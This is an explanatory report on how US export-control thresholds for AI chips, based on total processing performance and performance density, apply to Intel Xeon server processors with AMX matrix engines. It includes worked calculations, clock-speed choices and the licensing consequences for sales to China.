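# How US AI chip export thresholds apply to server CPUs with matrix engines

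## The chip rule and why server CPUs now matter to it

The United States restricts exports of the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. It identifies the chips by two calculated numbers rather than by name. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can multiply and add, and performance density is TPP divided by the area of silicon. If a chip exceeds certain values, a company needs a licence, or must at least notify BIS, before selling it to China.

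Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators. Since 2023, Intel has also built matrix-multiplication hardware into its server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary data-centre software. Arm, which licenses its processor designs to many other companies, has defined instructions for similar hardware. The largest of these CPUs now have a TPP at which a data-centre GPU would need a licence.

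### Export codes and licences

BIS keeps a catalogue of sensitive products, the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code such as 3A090. The first digit gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security). The letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment and components, D for software, E for technology). Subparagraphs follow a full stop, as in 3A090.a.

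Exporters normally determine for themselves which ECCN describes their product. They then check whether the reasons for control attached to that entry apply to the destination. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the regulation, lists only anti-terrorism for 3A991, the entry that includes ordinary microprocessors. That reason alone does not trigger a licence requirement for China. For 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the list adds regional stability, which does trigger one.

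If an export requires a licence, the exporter can look for a licence exception, which BIS's *License exceptions* defines as an authorisation to export under stated conditions without a licence. If no exception fits, the exporter must apply for a licence. BIS publishes the standard it will use to judge each type of application. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open, while a presumption of denial means BIS will normally refuse.

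BIS introduced 3A090 on 7 October 2022. BIS (2023) said the rule's purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, and argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. The 2022 test required both a certain level of processing performance and a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-transfer condition and replaced the old criteria with the present paragraphs .a and .b, partly to simplify the calculation.

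The 2023 revision also covered products that already had a different ECCN. A chip with encryption functions, for example, may belong in category 5 rather than category 3. BIS therefore added a .z paragraph to nine other ECCNs for products that also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. A product in 5A992, one of the encryption entries, becomes 5A992.z if it meets those limits, and the AI chip controls then apply to it.

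### CPUs, GPUs and matrix engines

A server CPU has from a few cores to a few hundred, and each core can run its own program. Much of the silicon is used to make unpredictable code run quickly, with circuits that predict the next instruction and keep recently used data close at hand. A GPU uses far more of its silicon for arithmetic units, thousands of which perform the same operation on different numbers at once. An AI server usually contains both. The CPU runs the operating system and prepares the data, and the GPUs do most of the arithmetic.

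Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which a computer combines two tables of numbers into a third. It computes each entry by repeatedly multiplying a pair of numbers and adding the product to a running total. Each such step is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC.

A matrix engine is hardware in a processor that multiplies small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Without one, a CPU core relies on vector instructions, which work along a single row of numbers at a time. Working on whole blocks lets the core use each number many times after loading it. Multiplying two blocks of 16 by 16 takes 4,096 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) but only 512 input numbers, so each input is used in 16 multiplications. Designers can therefore add many multipliers to a core without speeding up its data supply to match.

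Intel's matrix engine, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), has been in each performance core (the larger of Intel's two core types) of its Xeon server processors since 2023. Arm's instruction set for such engines is the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). CPU makers add this hardware because many servers run AI models only some of the time, or run models too small to keep a GPU busy. A CPU with a matrix engine can handle that work using the server's main memory, so the customer avoids buying an accelerator that would often sit idle. A matrix engine also raises the chip's TPP under the export rule, because TPP depends on the peak rate of MACs and on nothing else that a CPU does.

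### The thresholds

BIS defines a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes the factor of 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, so a chip that handles 16-bit numbers at half the rate of 8-bit numbers scores the same on both. In the eCFR's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4800. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

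To calculate performance density, the exporter divides TPP by the applicable die area. This area is the total, in square millimetres, of all logic dies (silicon that computes, as opposed to memory) made on a process with non-planar transistors, such as the FinFETs in all recent server processors.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
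| 3A090.b | 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| 4A090 (computers) | Depends on the chip inside | Depends on the chip inside |

A chip needs to satisfy only one row to fall in a class. 4A090 extends the control to computers that contain such a chip, so a server's status depends on how its chip is classified. If the notes to 3A090 exclude a chip, that chip does not bring the computer into 4A090 or a .z paragraph.

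Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres stay out of both classes unless their TPP reaches 4800. This exclusion helps makers of gaming cards and laptop processors, but it does not help makers of server CPUs, because those chips are sold mainly for data centres.

A chip with a TPP of 1600 falls under 3A090 only if its density is also at least 3.2 for 3A090.b, or at least 5.92 for 3A090.a. At exactly 1600, that means an applicable die area of no more than 500 mm² for 3A090.b and about 270 mm² for 3A090.a. These rows cover small, dense chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers to match a bigger one.

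Large server CPUs have the opposite profile, because their matrix engines share the package with the rest of each core, the caches, the memory controllers and the links to other devices. TPP equals density multiplied by applicable die area, so a density of 3.2 gives a TPP of 2400 at 750 mm². Any chip with at least that area that meets the 3.2 condition therefore has a TPP of at least 2400. Similarly, a density of 5.92 gives a TPP of 4800 at about 811 mm², so above that area the 5.92 condition catches no chips that the 4800 limit would miss.

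For a CPU with more than about 811 mm² of applicable die area, only two thresholds matter: a TPP of 2400 with a density of 1.6, and a TPP of 4800 at any density. A larger die area raises the TPP needed to reach a density of 1.6. A package with 2,000 mm² needs a TPP of 3200. One with 3,000 mm² needs 4800, so 3A090.b no longer applies to it.

### What each class means for a sale to China

Both classes require a licence for China, unless an exception applies. China belongs to Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies headquartered there when they buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed how several other countries are treated. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored the earlier licence requirements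 for country groups that include D:5, so a direct sale to China still needs authorisation.

The exception that matters most here is License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in the October 2023 revision. It lets a company export to China without a licence if it notifies BIS beforehand. The exception, set out in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, covers 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, but excludes items that are both meant for data centres and within the limits of 3A090.a. The maker of a server CPU can therefore use NAC if the chip falls under 3A090.b, but has to apply for a licence if it falls under 3A090.a.

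NAC appears to remain in force in December 2026. In August, eCFR still listed it as available for 3A090.b chips meant for data centres. The November rule abolished some licence exceptions, but as part of withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Commerce Department never enforced. NAC is more than a year older than that scheme, and the summary of changes in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not mention it.

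For chips that do need a licence, the chances of getting one improved in January 2026. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of two data-centre GPUs, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in return for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

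Any current server CPU is far below the bandwidth limit. Twelve channels of memory running at 8,800 million transfers per second, a top configuration for a server processor launched in 2024, carry about 845 GB/s. The harder part for an applicant is the list of conditions that BIS attached:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, on 15 January 2026.
- Exports must not delay orders from US customers or divert foundry capacity from them.
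- Shipments to China and Macau can total at most half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chip's specifications before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.

The policy also applies only to exports from the United States. Companies shipping from a plant or warehouse in another country still face a presumption of denial, which limits the value of the change for processors packaged abroad. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), another law firm's summary, therefore states that the presumption of denial still applies in most circumstances. BIS expected only about 100 additional applications a year.

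These consequences would be considerable for an ordinary server processor, which makers sell in large volumes through distributors and inside other companies' machines. Intel's Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, each with its own AMX engine, and by one reading of the TPP formula it exceeds 4800. That would put it under 3A090.a, so Intel could not use NAC, each sale to China would need a licence, and any server containing the chip would come under the same controls. Yet Intel lists the 6980P under an ordinary encryption code.

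## Calculating total processing performance for a Xeon with AMX

The TPP of a Xeon depends on the number of cores, the number of multiply-accumulates that each core's AMX engine can complete per clock cycle, and the clock speed. The engine handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but TPP multiplies throughput by bit length, so each core contributes 16.384 TPP per gigahertz in either format. The 128-core Xeon 6980P therefore reaches a TPP of 4800 at 2.29 GHz.

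### What the exporter has to count

BIS sets out the calculation of total processing performance (TPP) in a technical note to 3A090. The formula dates from October 2023, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats it unchanged. BIS's January 2026 licensing policy refers to the same note and requires applicants to state their chip's TPP and its peak power consumption at maximum TPP. An independent laboratory must be able to confirm the TPP.

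The exporter has to calculate MacTOPS at its theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its literature. (The published wording is "annual or brochure", apparently a slip for "a manual or brochure".)

A data sheet that gives a rate in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraflops (the same for floating-point numbers) normally includes the factor of 2, so the exporter only has to multiply the rate by the bit length. The factor is easy to miss. On Intel's support forum, the user oleotiger1 calculated 32 operations per cycle for a 3rd-generation Xeon core working on 32-bit numbers, and asked why Intel's documents gave 64. The core has two vector units that each hold sixteen 32-bit numbers, so it does 32 multiply-accumulates per cycle, and each counts as two operations.

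The running total to which the chip adds each product may be wider than the inputs, but its width does not affect the bit length. AMX, for example, multiplies 8-bit integers and keeps the total in 32 bits. If BIS used the total's width, a Xeon's TPP on 8-bit integers would be four times as high.

Some GPUs can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and their makers advertise a higher rate for such "sparse" matrices. BIS counts only the rate for dense matrices, for which the chip performs every multiplication. AMX has no sparse mode, so this rule does not change the result for a Xeon.

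Last, the exporter adds up the TPP of all processing units on the integrated circuit. For a Xeon, this includes at least every core that has an AMX engine. Most Xeon cores can run two threads at once, but both threads share one engine, so the exporter counts cores, not threads. The sum covers only one chip, so two 64-core Xeons in one server do not count as a 128-core processor.

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, is a convenient check on the formula. Nvidia rates it at 312 teraflops for dense matrices of 16-bit numbers:

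312 × 16 = 4992

The A100's TPP therefore exceeds 4800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a at any performance density. Its rating of 624 TOPS for dense matrices of 8-bit integers also gives a TPP of 4992. Nvidia advertises 624 teraflops for sparse 16-bit matrices, and the TPP would be 9984 if BIS counted that figure.

Nvidia's ratings cover the whole chip, so calculating total processing performance takes one multiplication. Intel states the speed of AMX per core and per clock cycle, so the exporter first has to multiply that figure by the number of cores and the clock frequency.

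### The rate of one AMX engine

AMX gives each core eight registers called tiles and a unit that multiplies one tile by another. A tile holds at most 16 rows of 64 bytes each, according to a programming guide by the software company Fixstars (2025).

An 8-bit integer takes up one byte, so a full tile holds a block of 16 by 64 such integers. One instruction multiplies this block by a second one of 64 by 16, and adds the products to a third tile that holds 16 by 16 running totals. Each of the 256 totals needs 64 multiply-accumulates:

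16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 MACs

The engine takes 16 cycles to carry out the instruction, one for each row of the first tile. It therefore performs 1,024 MACs, or 2,048 operations, per cycle. Intel's *Performance Index*, which collects the evidence behind the company's performance claims, gives the same figure for Sapphire Rapids, the 4th-generation Xeon.

BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in AI, takes two bytes per number, so a row holds 32 numbers instead of 64. The instruction then performs 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 MACs in the same 16 cycles, or 1,024 operations per cycle, which also matches Intel's figure.

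At a clock speed of 1 GHz, a core goes through a billion cycles per second. Its TPP is then:

| Data type | Operations per cycle | Trillions of operations per second at 1 GHz | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 2,048 | 2.048 | 8 | 16.384 |
| BF16 | 1,024 | 1.024 | 16 | 16.384 |

The results agree because the size of a tile in bytes is fixed. Numbers that are twice as wide leave room for half as many, and the higher bit length makes up for the lower rate. The requirement to use the highest TPP across data types therefore has no effect on a Xeon, and the whole calculation reduces to one line:

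TPP = 16.384 × number of cores × clock speed in GHz

The choice of data type greatly affects how fast an AI model runs. In Intel's published results for 5th-generation Xeons, ChatGLM3-6B, a language model with about 6 billion parameters, handled one request at a time and produced 79 tokens (word fragments) per second using AMX on 8-bit integers, and 43 using BF16. The processor has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory for every token, so storing them in half the space nearly doubles the speed.

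These results also show that actual use can fall far below the theoretical peak. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so 79 tokens per second corresponds to about 1 trillion operations per second. With 30 requests at once, the system reached 526 tokens per second, or about 6 trillion operations per second, not counting the work of reading the prompts. A single 64-core Xeon running at 2 GHz has a theoretical peak of 262 trillion operations per second, which is the figure BIS would use to calculate total processing performance.

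Intel calculates its figures on much the same basis as BIS. It describes the 2,048 as a peak architectural capability per core, assuming the processor is fully busy. In theory, AMX is eight times as fast as the older vector hardware on 8-bit integers. Intel measured a speed-up close to that, about 7.8 times, when it ran an optimised matrix multiplication on pre-production 4th-generation chips.

The evidence for later Xeons is less direct. Intel's results for the 5th generation show AMX processing the same two data types but don't include a rate per cycle. For Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, code-named Granite Rapids, the best evidence is the tile size. Fixstars gives the same limits for all AMX processors available in August 2025, including the Granite Rapids-D variant. A full 8-bit instruction therefore still performs 16,384 MACs, and the rate could have risen only if the engine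 now finishes in fewer than 16 cycles. Intel would have had good reason to advertise such an improvement, so an unchanged rate is a reasonable but unconfirmed assumption for the 6980P.

Granite Rapids added new AMX instructions, including one for FP16, another 16-bit floating-point format. FP16 numbers take up as much room in a tile as BF16 numbers. If the engine handles both formats at the same speed, they give the same TPP.

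### The thresholds in core-GHz

Every core contributes equally, so the thresholds can be expressed in core-GHz, the number of cores multiplied by the clock speed. A TPP of 1600 corresponds to about 98 core-GHz, 2400 to about 146 and 4800 to about 293. Dividing these figures by a processor's number of cores gives the clock speed at which it reaches each threshold.

| Cores | Example | TPP per GHz | GHz for 1600 | GHz for 2400 | GHz for 4800 |
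|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | A large 4th-generation Xeon | 918 | 1.74 | 2.62 | 5.23 |
| 64 | The largest 5th-generation Xeon | 1,049 | 1.53 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 128 | Xeon 6980P | 2,097 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 2.29 |

4th- and 5th-generation Xeons fall well short of 4800, because reaching it would require all cores to run at 4.5 GHz or more, and no server CPU of this size does that. They can exceed 1600 and 2400 at ordinary clock speeds, but those thresholds apply only in combination with performance density, which depends on die area.

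Xeon 6 was the first generation that could realistically reach 4800, because doubling the number of cores halved the clock speed required, from 4.58 GHz to 2.29 GHz. Intel specifies several clock speeds for the 6980P, some below 2.29 GHz and some above, so whether it reaches 4800 depends on which one the exporter has to use.

### Whether the vector units count as well

Each core with an AMX engine also has vector units that perform multiply-accumulates using an older instruction set, AVX-512. BIS tells exporters to add up all processing units on the chip, so a Xeon's TPP may need to include both the AMX engines and the vector units.

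On 8-bit integers the vector units manage 256 operations per cycle, one eighth of the AMX rate. They contribute a TPP of 2.048 per core-GHz. The data type drops out here too, since 64 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers give the same result. (Intel's *Performance Index* sets the 64 beside the BF16 rate of AMX without naming a data type. In the Chinese edition of its AMX brief, *借助英特尔® 高级矩阵扩展（英特尔® AMX）加速人工智能 (AI) 工作负载* (2023), Intel identifies it as the rate of the previous generation on 32-bit numbers.)

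Adding the two gives 18.432 per core-GHz, an increase of 12.5%, and lowers every threshold accordingly:

| TPP | Core-GHz, AMX alone | Core-GHz, AMX and vector units |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 97.7 | 86.8 |
| 2400 | 146.5 | 130.2 |
| 4800 | 293.0 | 260.4 |

A 128-core Xeon would then reach a TPP of 4800 at 2.03 GHz instead of 2.29 GHz. The choice affects whether a processor reaches a threshold only if its TPP from AMX alone is just below it. For the 4800 threshold, that means a TPP between about 4267 and 4800.

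The case for adding rests on the breadth of the rule. BIS does not define "processing unit", and Intel's descriptions make AMX sound like a separate one. Intel calls AMX "a dedicated hardware block" on the core on its product page. In an earlier brief, Intel (2022) described the part that does the multiplying as an accelerator engine.

The AMX and vector units can apparently also work at the same time. The evidence is weak, since it comes from an Intel-sponsored article that a member of an investors' forum reposted as *Intel advertorial about "the age of acceleration engines"*. But simultaneous operation is plausible, because a tile multiplication keeps the AMX engine busy for 16 cycles, and the core can issue vector instructions in the meantime. If both can run at once, the core's theoretical maximum rate is the sum of their rates.

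However, BIS tells exporters to assume that the peak is the highest value the manufacturer claims. Intel claims 2,048 operations per cycle with AMX and 256 without it. It presents these as alternatives, so the highest claimed value is the AMX rate alone. An exporter who uses 2,048 therefore follows the BIS note as written.

BIS's use of similar terms elsewhere also suggests that a processing unit is larger than part of a core. When BIS rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, it placed a similar formula in 3A991.p, a lesser entry for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. The notes to that entry list central processing units, graphics processing units, tensor processing units and neural processors. On this view, the instruction to add up units is for chips that combine several processors, such as a laptop chip with a CPU, a GPU and a neural processor. This argument is weaker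 than the one from Intel's published rate, because even if the whole CPU is a single processing unit, its theoretical peak could include the vector hardware.

Practice with GPUs also suggests that TPP does not add the performance of a chip's ordinary arithmetic units to that of its matrix engines. Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre GPU with both kinds of unit, for the Chinese market after BIS issued the October 2023 rule. Its matrix engines, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, deliver 148 teraflops on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 2368, just below the 2400 threshold. Its ordinary units deliver another 44 teraflops on 32-bit numbers, worth 1408. Adding them would bring the total to 3776, which on a die of about 814 mm² falls well inside 3A090.b. A rating so close to 2400 is hard to explain unless Nvidia left the ordinary units out.

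BIS has given little guidance on this point. The part of its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) on the revised chip parameters covers only how to measure die area. Counting AMX alone is the better reading, mainly because BIS ties the peak to the maker's published figure. If a threshold lies between the two totals for a company's chip, the company could still ask BIS for a formal classification before relying on this reading.

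A Xeon's other accelerators, which handle encryption, compression and moving data, have little effect on the total because they are not built for matrix multiplication.

### Diamond Rapids

Intel (2026) said in August at Hot Chips, an annual processor design conference, that its next large server processor, code-named Diamond Rapids, will have up to 256 cores. That is twice as many as the 6980P has (eWeek, *Intel's 256-Core Diamond Rapids Xeon Targets AMD's Venice in 2027*, 2026). The package contains 16 small dies with up to 16 cores each (ServeTheHome, *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

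Earlier reports gave a lower maximum of 192 cores. TechSpot's *Intel Diamond Rapids server CPU with up to 192 cores* relied on a leak from July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' CPUs officially launching in 2027* reported Intel's June 2026 promise of 50% more cores than Xeon 6, which also comes to 192. ServeTheHome had the impression that Intel added the 256-core version only shortly before the conference. However, Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027* described a leak in May that already mentioned 256 cores at launch and a 512-core version some months later. Intel has not confirmed the 512-core version.

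If the AMX rate per core stays the same, the thresholds look like this:

| Cores | Status | TPP per GHz | GHz for 4800 | TPP at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | Earlier reports | 3,146 | 1.53 | 6,291 |
| 256 | Announced by Intel | 4,194 | 1.14 | 8,389 |
| 512 | Leak | 8,389 | 0.57 | 16,777 |

Large server processors normally run at around 2 GHz or faster. At 2 GHz, the 256-core version would have a TPP about 1.7 times that of an A100. The clock speed used in the calculation, which determines the result for the 6980P, would hardly matter here, and neither would whether the vector units are counted. Only models with fewer cores could stay below 4800, with a maximum of 146 cores at 2 GHz.

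The rate per cycle may change in Diamond Rapids, since Intel describes its AMX engine as enhanced. ServeTheHome's detailed account of the presentation doesn't include a rate. According to TechSpot, the new engine will support two more number formats, FP8 and TF32, which would not raise the TPP by themselves. FP8 numbers are 8 bits wide, so at the speed of 8-bit integers they give the same 16.384 per core-GHz. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but only 19 carry information. At half the BF16 rate, they give 16.384 if the exporter counts 32 bits and 9.728 if the exporter counts 19. If Intel doubled the number of operations per cycle, however, the 256-core version would reach a TPP of 4800 at 0.57 GHz.

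Intel plans to launch Diamond Rapids in 2027, and ServeTheHome expects it in the second half of the year. That is too late for the case-by-case review of sales to China that BIS introduced in January 2026, which is open only to chips that were already on sale in the United States at that time. The 6980P, which Intel launched in 2024, meets that condition. If BIS treats Diamond Rapids as a 3A090.a chip and keeps its present policy, it will review applications to sell the processor to China under a presumption of denial.

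## Which clock speed counts

At its base clock of 2.0 GHz, the Xeon 6980P has a TPP of 4194, below the 4800 threshold. At 3.2 GHz, the highest speed Intel specifies with all cores active, its TPP is 6711, above the threshold. BIS has not told exporters which clock to use. Its wording fits the all-core speed best, but AMD and Intel appear to have used other clocks, some higher and some lower, to calculate an older export measure.

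### The clocks of a Xeon

A processor's clock rises and falls while it runs. A higher clock also needs a higher voltage, so power consumption climbs faster than speed. The 6980P has a power rating of 500 watts, and it keeps adjusting its clock to stay within limits on power and temperature. Intel describes the range with three figures:

- The base clock is the speed the processor can hold at its rated power on a demanding workload that Intel defines. For the 6980P it is 2.0 GHz.
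- The all-core turbo is the highest speed Intel specifies with every core active, here 3.2 GHz.
- The maximum turbo is the highest speed of a single core when the others leave enough power to spare, here 3.9 GHz.

A processor multiplying matrices may run more slowly than any of these speeds. On Intel's support forum, John McCalpin, a specialist in high-performance computing, explained that each Xeon contains an internal table of minimum and maximum clock speeds. The table has separate values for ordinary instructions, 256-bit vector instructions and 512-bit AVX-512 instructions, with lower speeds for wider instructions. The values also depend on how many cores are active. The Xeon Platinum 8160, a 24-core processor from 2017, has a base clock of 2.1 GHz for ordinary code but 1.4 GHz for AVX-512.

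AMX does far more arithmetic per cycle than the vector units, so it probably lowers the clock too. Outsiders can't easily tell by how much. According to McCalpin, Intel stopped publishing the internal tables a few generations ago. The specification page of a recent Xeon lists the base clock, all-core turbo and maximum turbo, but no separate figure for AMX.

Even the base clock can have more than one value. Intel lists four base clocks for the 72-core Xeon 6960P, from 2.3 to 3.1 GHz, because the server's owner can choose between power profiles. The 3.1 GHz profile has the lowest TPP of the four, 2438, because it leaves only 48 cores active. The standard profile, with all 72 cores at 2.7 GHz, has a TPP of 3185.

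### Why GPU data sheets avoid the problem

When Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraflops, it has already chosen a clock. The chip has 108 blocks of arithmetic units, each of which performs 1,024 MACs per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and its boost clock is 1.41 GHz:

108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 GHz = 312 trillion operations per second

An A100 in a hot server may run below 1.41 GHz, but its TPP still follows from the 312 teraflops that Nvidia claims.

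Intel usually leaves out the last step. In its product brief for the Xeon 6700 and 6500 series, Intel advertises the same AMX rates per core and cycle as for the 4th generation, but neither a clock nor a total for the chip. (These series use the same generation of performance cores as the 6980P, so the brief also supports the assumption of an unchanged rate for that processor. It gives FP16 the same rate as BF16.)

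If Intel advertised the 6980P the way Nvidia advertises GPUs, using the all-core turbo clock, the data sheet would give 839 TOPS, and the exporter would multiply by 8 to get a TPP of 6711. Without such a figure, the exporter has to choose the clock speed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that BIS had not settled whether to use the base or boost (turbo) clock, and asked BIS to publish a standard for CPUs. For its own estimates, CSET used the all-core boost clock where it could find one.

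### TPP at each clock

The table gives the TPP of seven Xeon 6 processors and the largest 5th-generation Xeon, the 8592+, calculated with the formula from the previous section and counting AMX alone. The clock speed used for each figure is in brackets.

| Processor | Cores | Base clock | All-core turbo | Maximum turbo | GHz for 4800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6980P | 128 | 4194 (2.0) | 6711 (3.2) | 8179 (3.9) | 2.29 |
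| 6979P | 120 | 4129 (2.1) | 6291 (3.2) | 7668 (3.9) | 2.44 |
| 6972P | 96 | 3775 (2.4) | 5505 (3.5) | 6134 (3.9) | 3.05 |
| 6952P | 96 | 3303 (2.1) | 5033 (3.2) | 6134 (3.9) | 3.05 |
| 6787P | 86 | 2818 (2.0) | 4509 (3.2) | 5354 (3.8) | 3.41 |
| 6960P | 72 | 3185 (2.7) | 4483 (3.8) | 4601 (3.9) | 4.07 |
| 8592+ | 64 | 1992 (1.9) | 3041 (2.9) | 4089 (3.9) | 4.58 |
| 6747P | 48 | 2123 (2.7) | 2988 (3.8) | 3067 (3.9) | 6.10 |

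Intel's product pages confirm the base clocks of the 6980P and the 8592+, and Intel (2025) lists all three clocks for the mid-range 6747P. The remaining Xeon 6 figures come from *CPU Information*, a set of tables by Supermicro, which builds servers with these processors. Supermicro's three clocks for the 6747P match Intel's, which gives some reason to trust its other figures. The turbo clocks of the 8592+ come from the hardware database TechPowerUp.

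Four processors change class between the base clock and the all-core turbo: the 6980P, 6979P, 6972P and 6952P. They fall under 3A090.a at either turbo speed, but at the base clock they fall under 3A090.b at most. Whether Intel could sell them to China under License Exception NAC therefore depends on which speed counts.

If the vector units are not counted, the 6787P exceeds the 4800 threshold and falls under 3A090.a only when the exporter uses the maximum turbo. Counting them would raise its TPP at the all-core turbo from 4509 to 5073, which is also above the threshold. The 6980P at its base clock would stay below the threshold even with the vector units counted, at 4719.

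The 8592+ and 6747P cannot reach a total processing performance of 4800 at any published clock, but both cross 2400 between the base clock and the all-core turbo. At its base clock, the 8592+ would fall under 3A090.b only if its die area were 622 mm² or less, and a 64-core Xeon of its generation contains far more silicon than that. At the all-core turbo, it falls under 3A090.b if its performance density is at least 1.6. The choice of clock can therefore determine whether the chip is free of AI chip controls or falls into the lesser class.

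The 6960P is the only processor in the table whose TPP stays between 2400 and 4800 at all three clocks. Its classification may still depend on which clock is used, because performance density rises in proportion to the clock.

### Which clock fits BIS's wording

BIS says to calculate MacTOPS at its "maximum value theoretically possible" and to assume the manufacturer's highest claim. Together, these instructions narrow the choice of clock speed, though neither specifies one.

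The 6980P exceeds its 2.0 GHz base clock whenever power and temperature allow, so the base clock is not its maximum in theory or in practice. The base clock is convenient, because Intel puts it at the top of each product page and the processor can hold it for hours, but Intel also claims a higher clock. An exporter could object that Intel claims a clock and a rate per cycle but never a total, so there is no claimed value to exceed. Even then, the base clock would not meet the first instruction, because the processor can run faster.

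The clock speed sustained while all cores run AMX would most closely reflect the performance a buyer gets. If the 6980P settled at 1.8 GHz under such a load, its TPP would be 3775, and using the all-core turbo would overstate it by 78%. Controls on AI chips should arguably depend on the performance the chips can sustain for hours, since that is how companies use them.

However, BIS chose a theoretical measure. A sustained clock would also be hard to administer. When McCalpin ran the same benchmark on 1,736 servers, each with two Xeon 8160s, the results varied by almost 13%, although the processors were nominally identical. Cooling also affects the results, so two exporters could measure the same model and reach different classifications.

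Taken literally, "maximum" and "highest" suggest the maximum turbo frequency of 3.9 GHz. Using that figure also avoids any risk of understating the TPP. But TPP adds up the performance of all processing units, and Intel does not specify 3.9 GHz for all 128 cores at once. Multiplying the speed of the fastest core by 128 gives a rate that the chip cannot reach even under ideal conditions.

The TPP of the 64-core Xeon 6776P depends on which clock speed is used. Supermicro lists an all-core turbo of 3.6 GHz and a special turbo mode in which eight cores run at 4.6 GHz. If the exporter calculated TPP with all 64 cores at 4.6 GHz, the result would be 4823 and the chip would fall under 3A090.a. With eight cores at 4.6 GHz and the other 56 at the base clock of 2.3 GHz, the TPP is 2713, which is lower than the 3775 it reaches with all cores at 3.6 GHz.

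This leaves the all-core turbo as the best choice for anyone who has to work from Intel's specifications. It is the highest speed Intel publishes for all cores working at the same time, so it suits a formula that adds up all the units. Using it also resembles Nvidia's practice of rating a GPU at its boost clock with every unit busy.

The one serious argument for a lower figure is that the 3.2 GHz all-core turbo probably applies to ordinary instructions. If the 6980P's internal table sets a lower ceiling for AMX on all 128 cores, that ceiling is the theoretical maximum, however well the owner cools the processor. To keep the TPP below 4800, the ceiling would have to be under 2.29 GHz, about 28% below the all-core turbo. A reduction of that size is possible, since the 8160's base clock drops by a third under AVX-512. Intel knows the ceiling and could cite it in a classification request.

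### The clocks behind AMD's and Intel's APP figures

Processor makers already had to choose a clock for Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which BIS has used to classify computers since 2006. APP covers only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits wide, so AMX, which works on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, adds nothing to it. BIS explained the calculation in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). For a chip with identical cores it comes to:

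APP = W × number of cores × operations per cycle × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

The result is in weighted teraflops. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A chip counts as a vector processor only if it has vector registers that hold at least 64 numbers each. An AVX-512 register holds eight 64-bit numbers, so server CPUs from Intel and AMD have a weight of 0.3.

The APP rules are relevant to TPP because BIS used much the same language in both. As with TPP, exporters must calculate the APP rate at its "maximum value theoretically possible". The APP note also refers to what the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure", but there the phrase concerns whether a computer can perform operations simultaneously.

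BIS wrote the guide when processors had a single rated clock, and none of its worked examples involves a turbo mode, but some of its answers are still relevant. If a processor can operate in different modes, the exporter has to use the one with the highest APP. By analogy, the 6960P's slower power profiles would not count, and using the base clock instead of turbo would be hard to justify. BIS also described APP as a "not to exceed" value that ignores memory, which is hard to reconcile with using a sustained clock.

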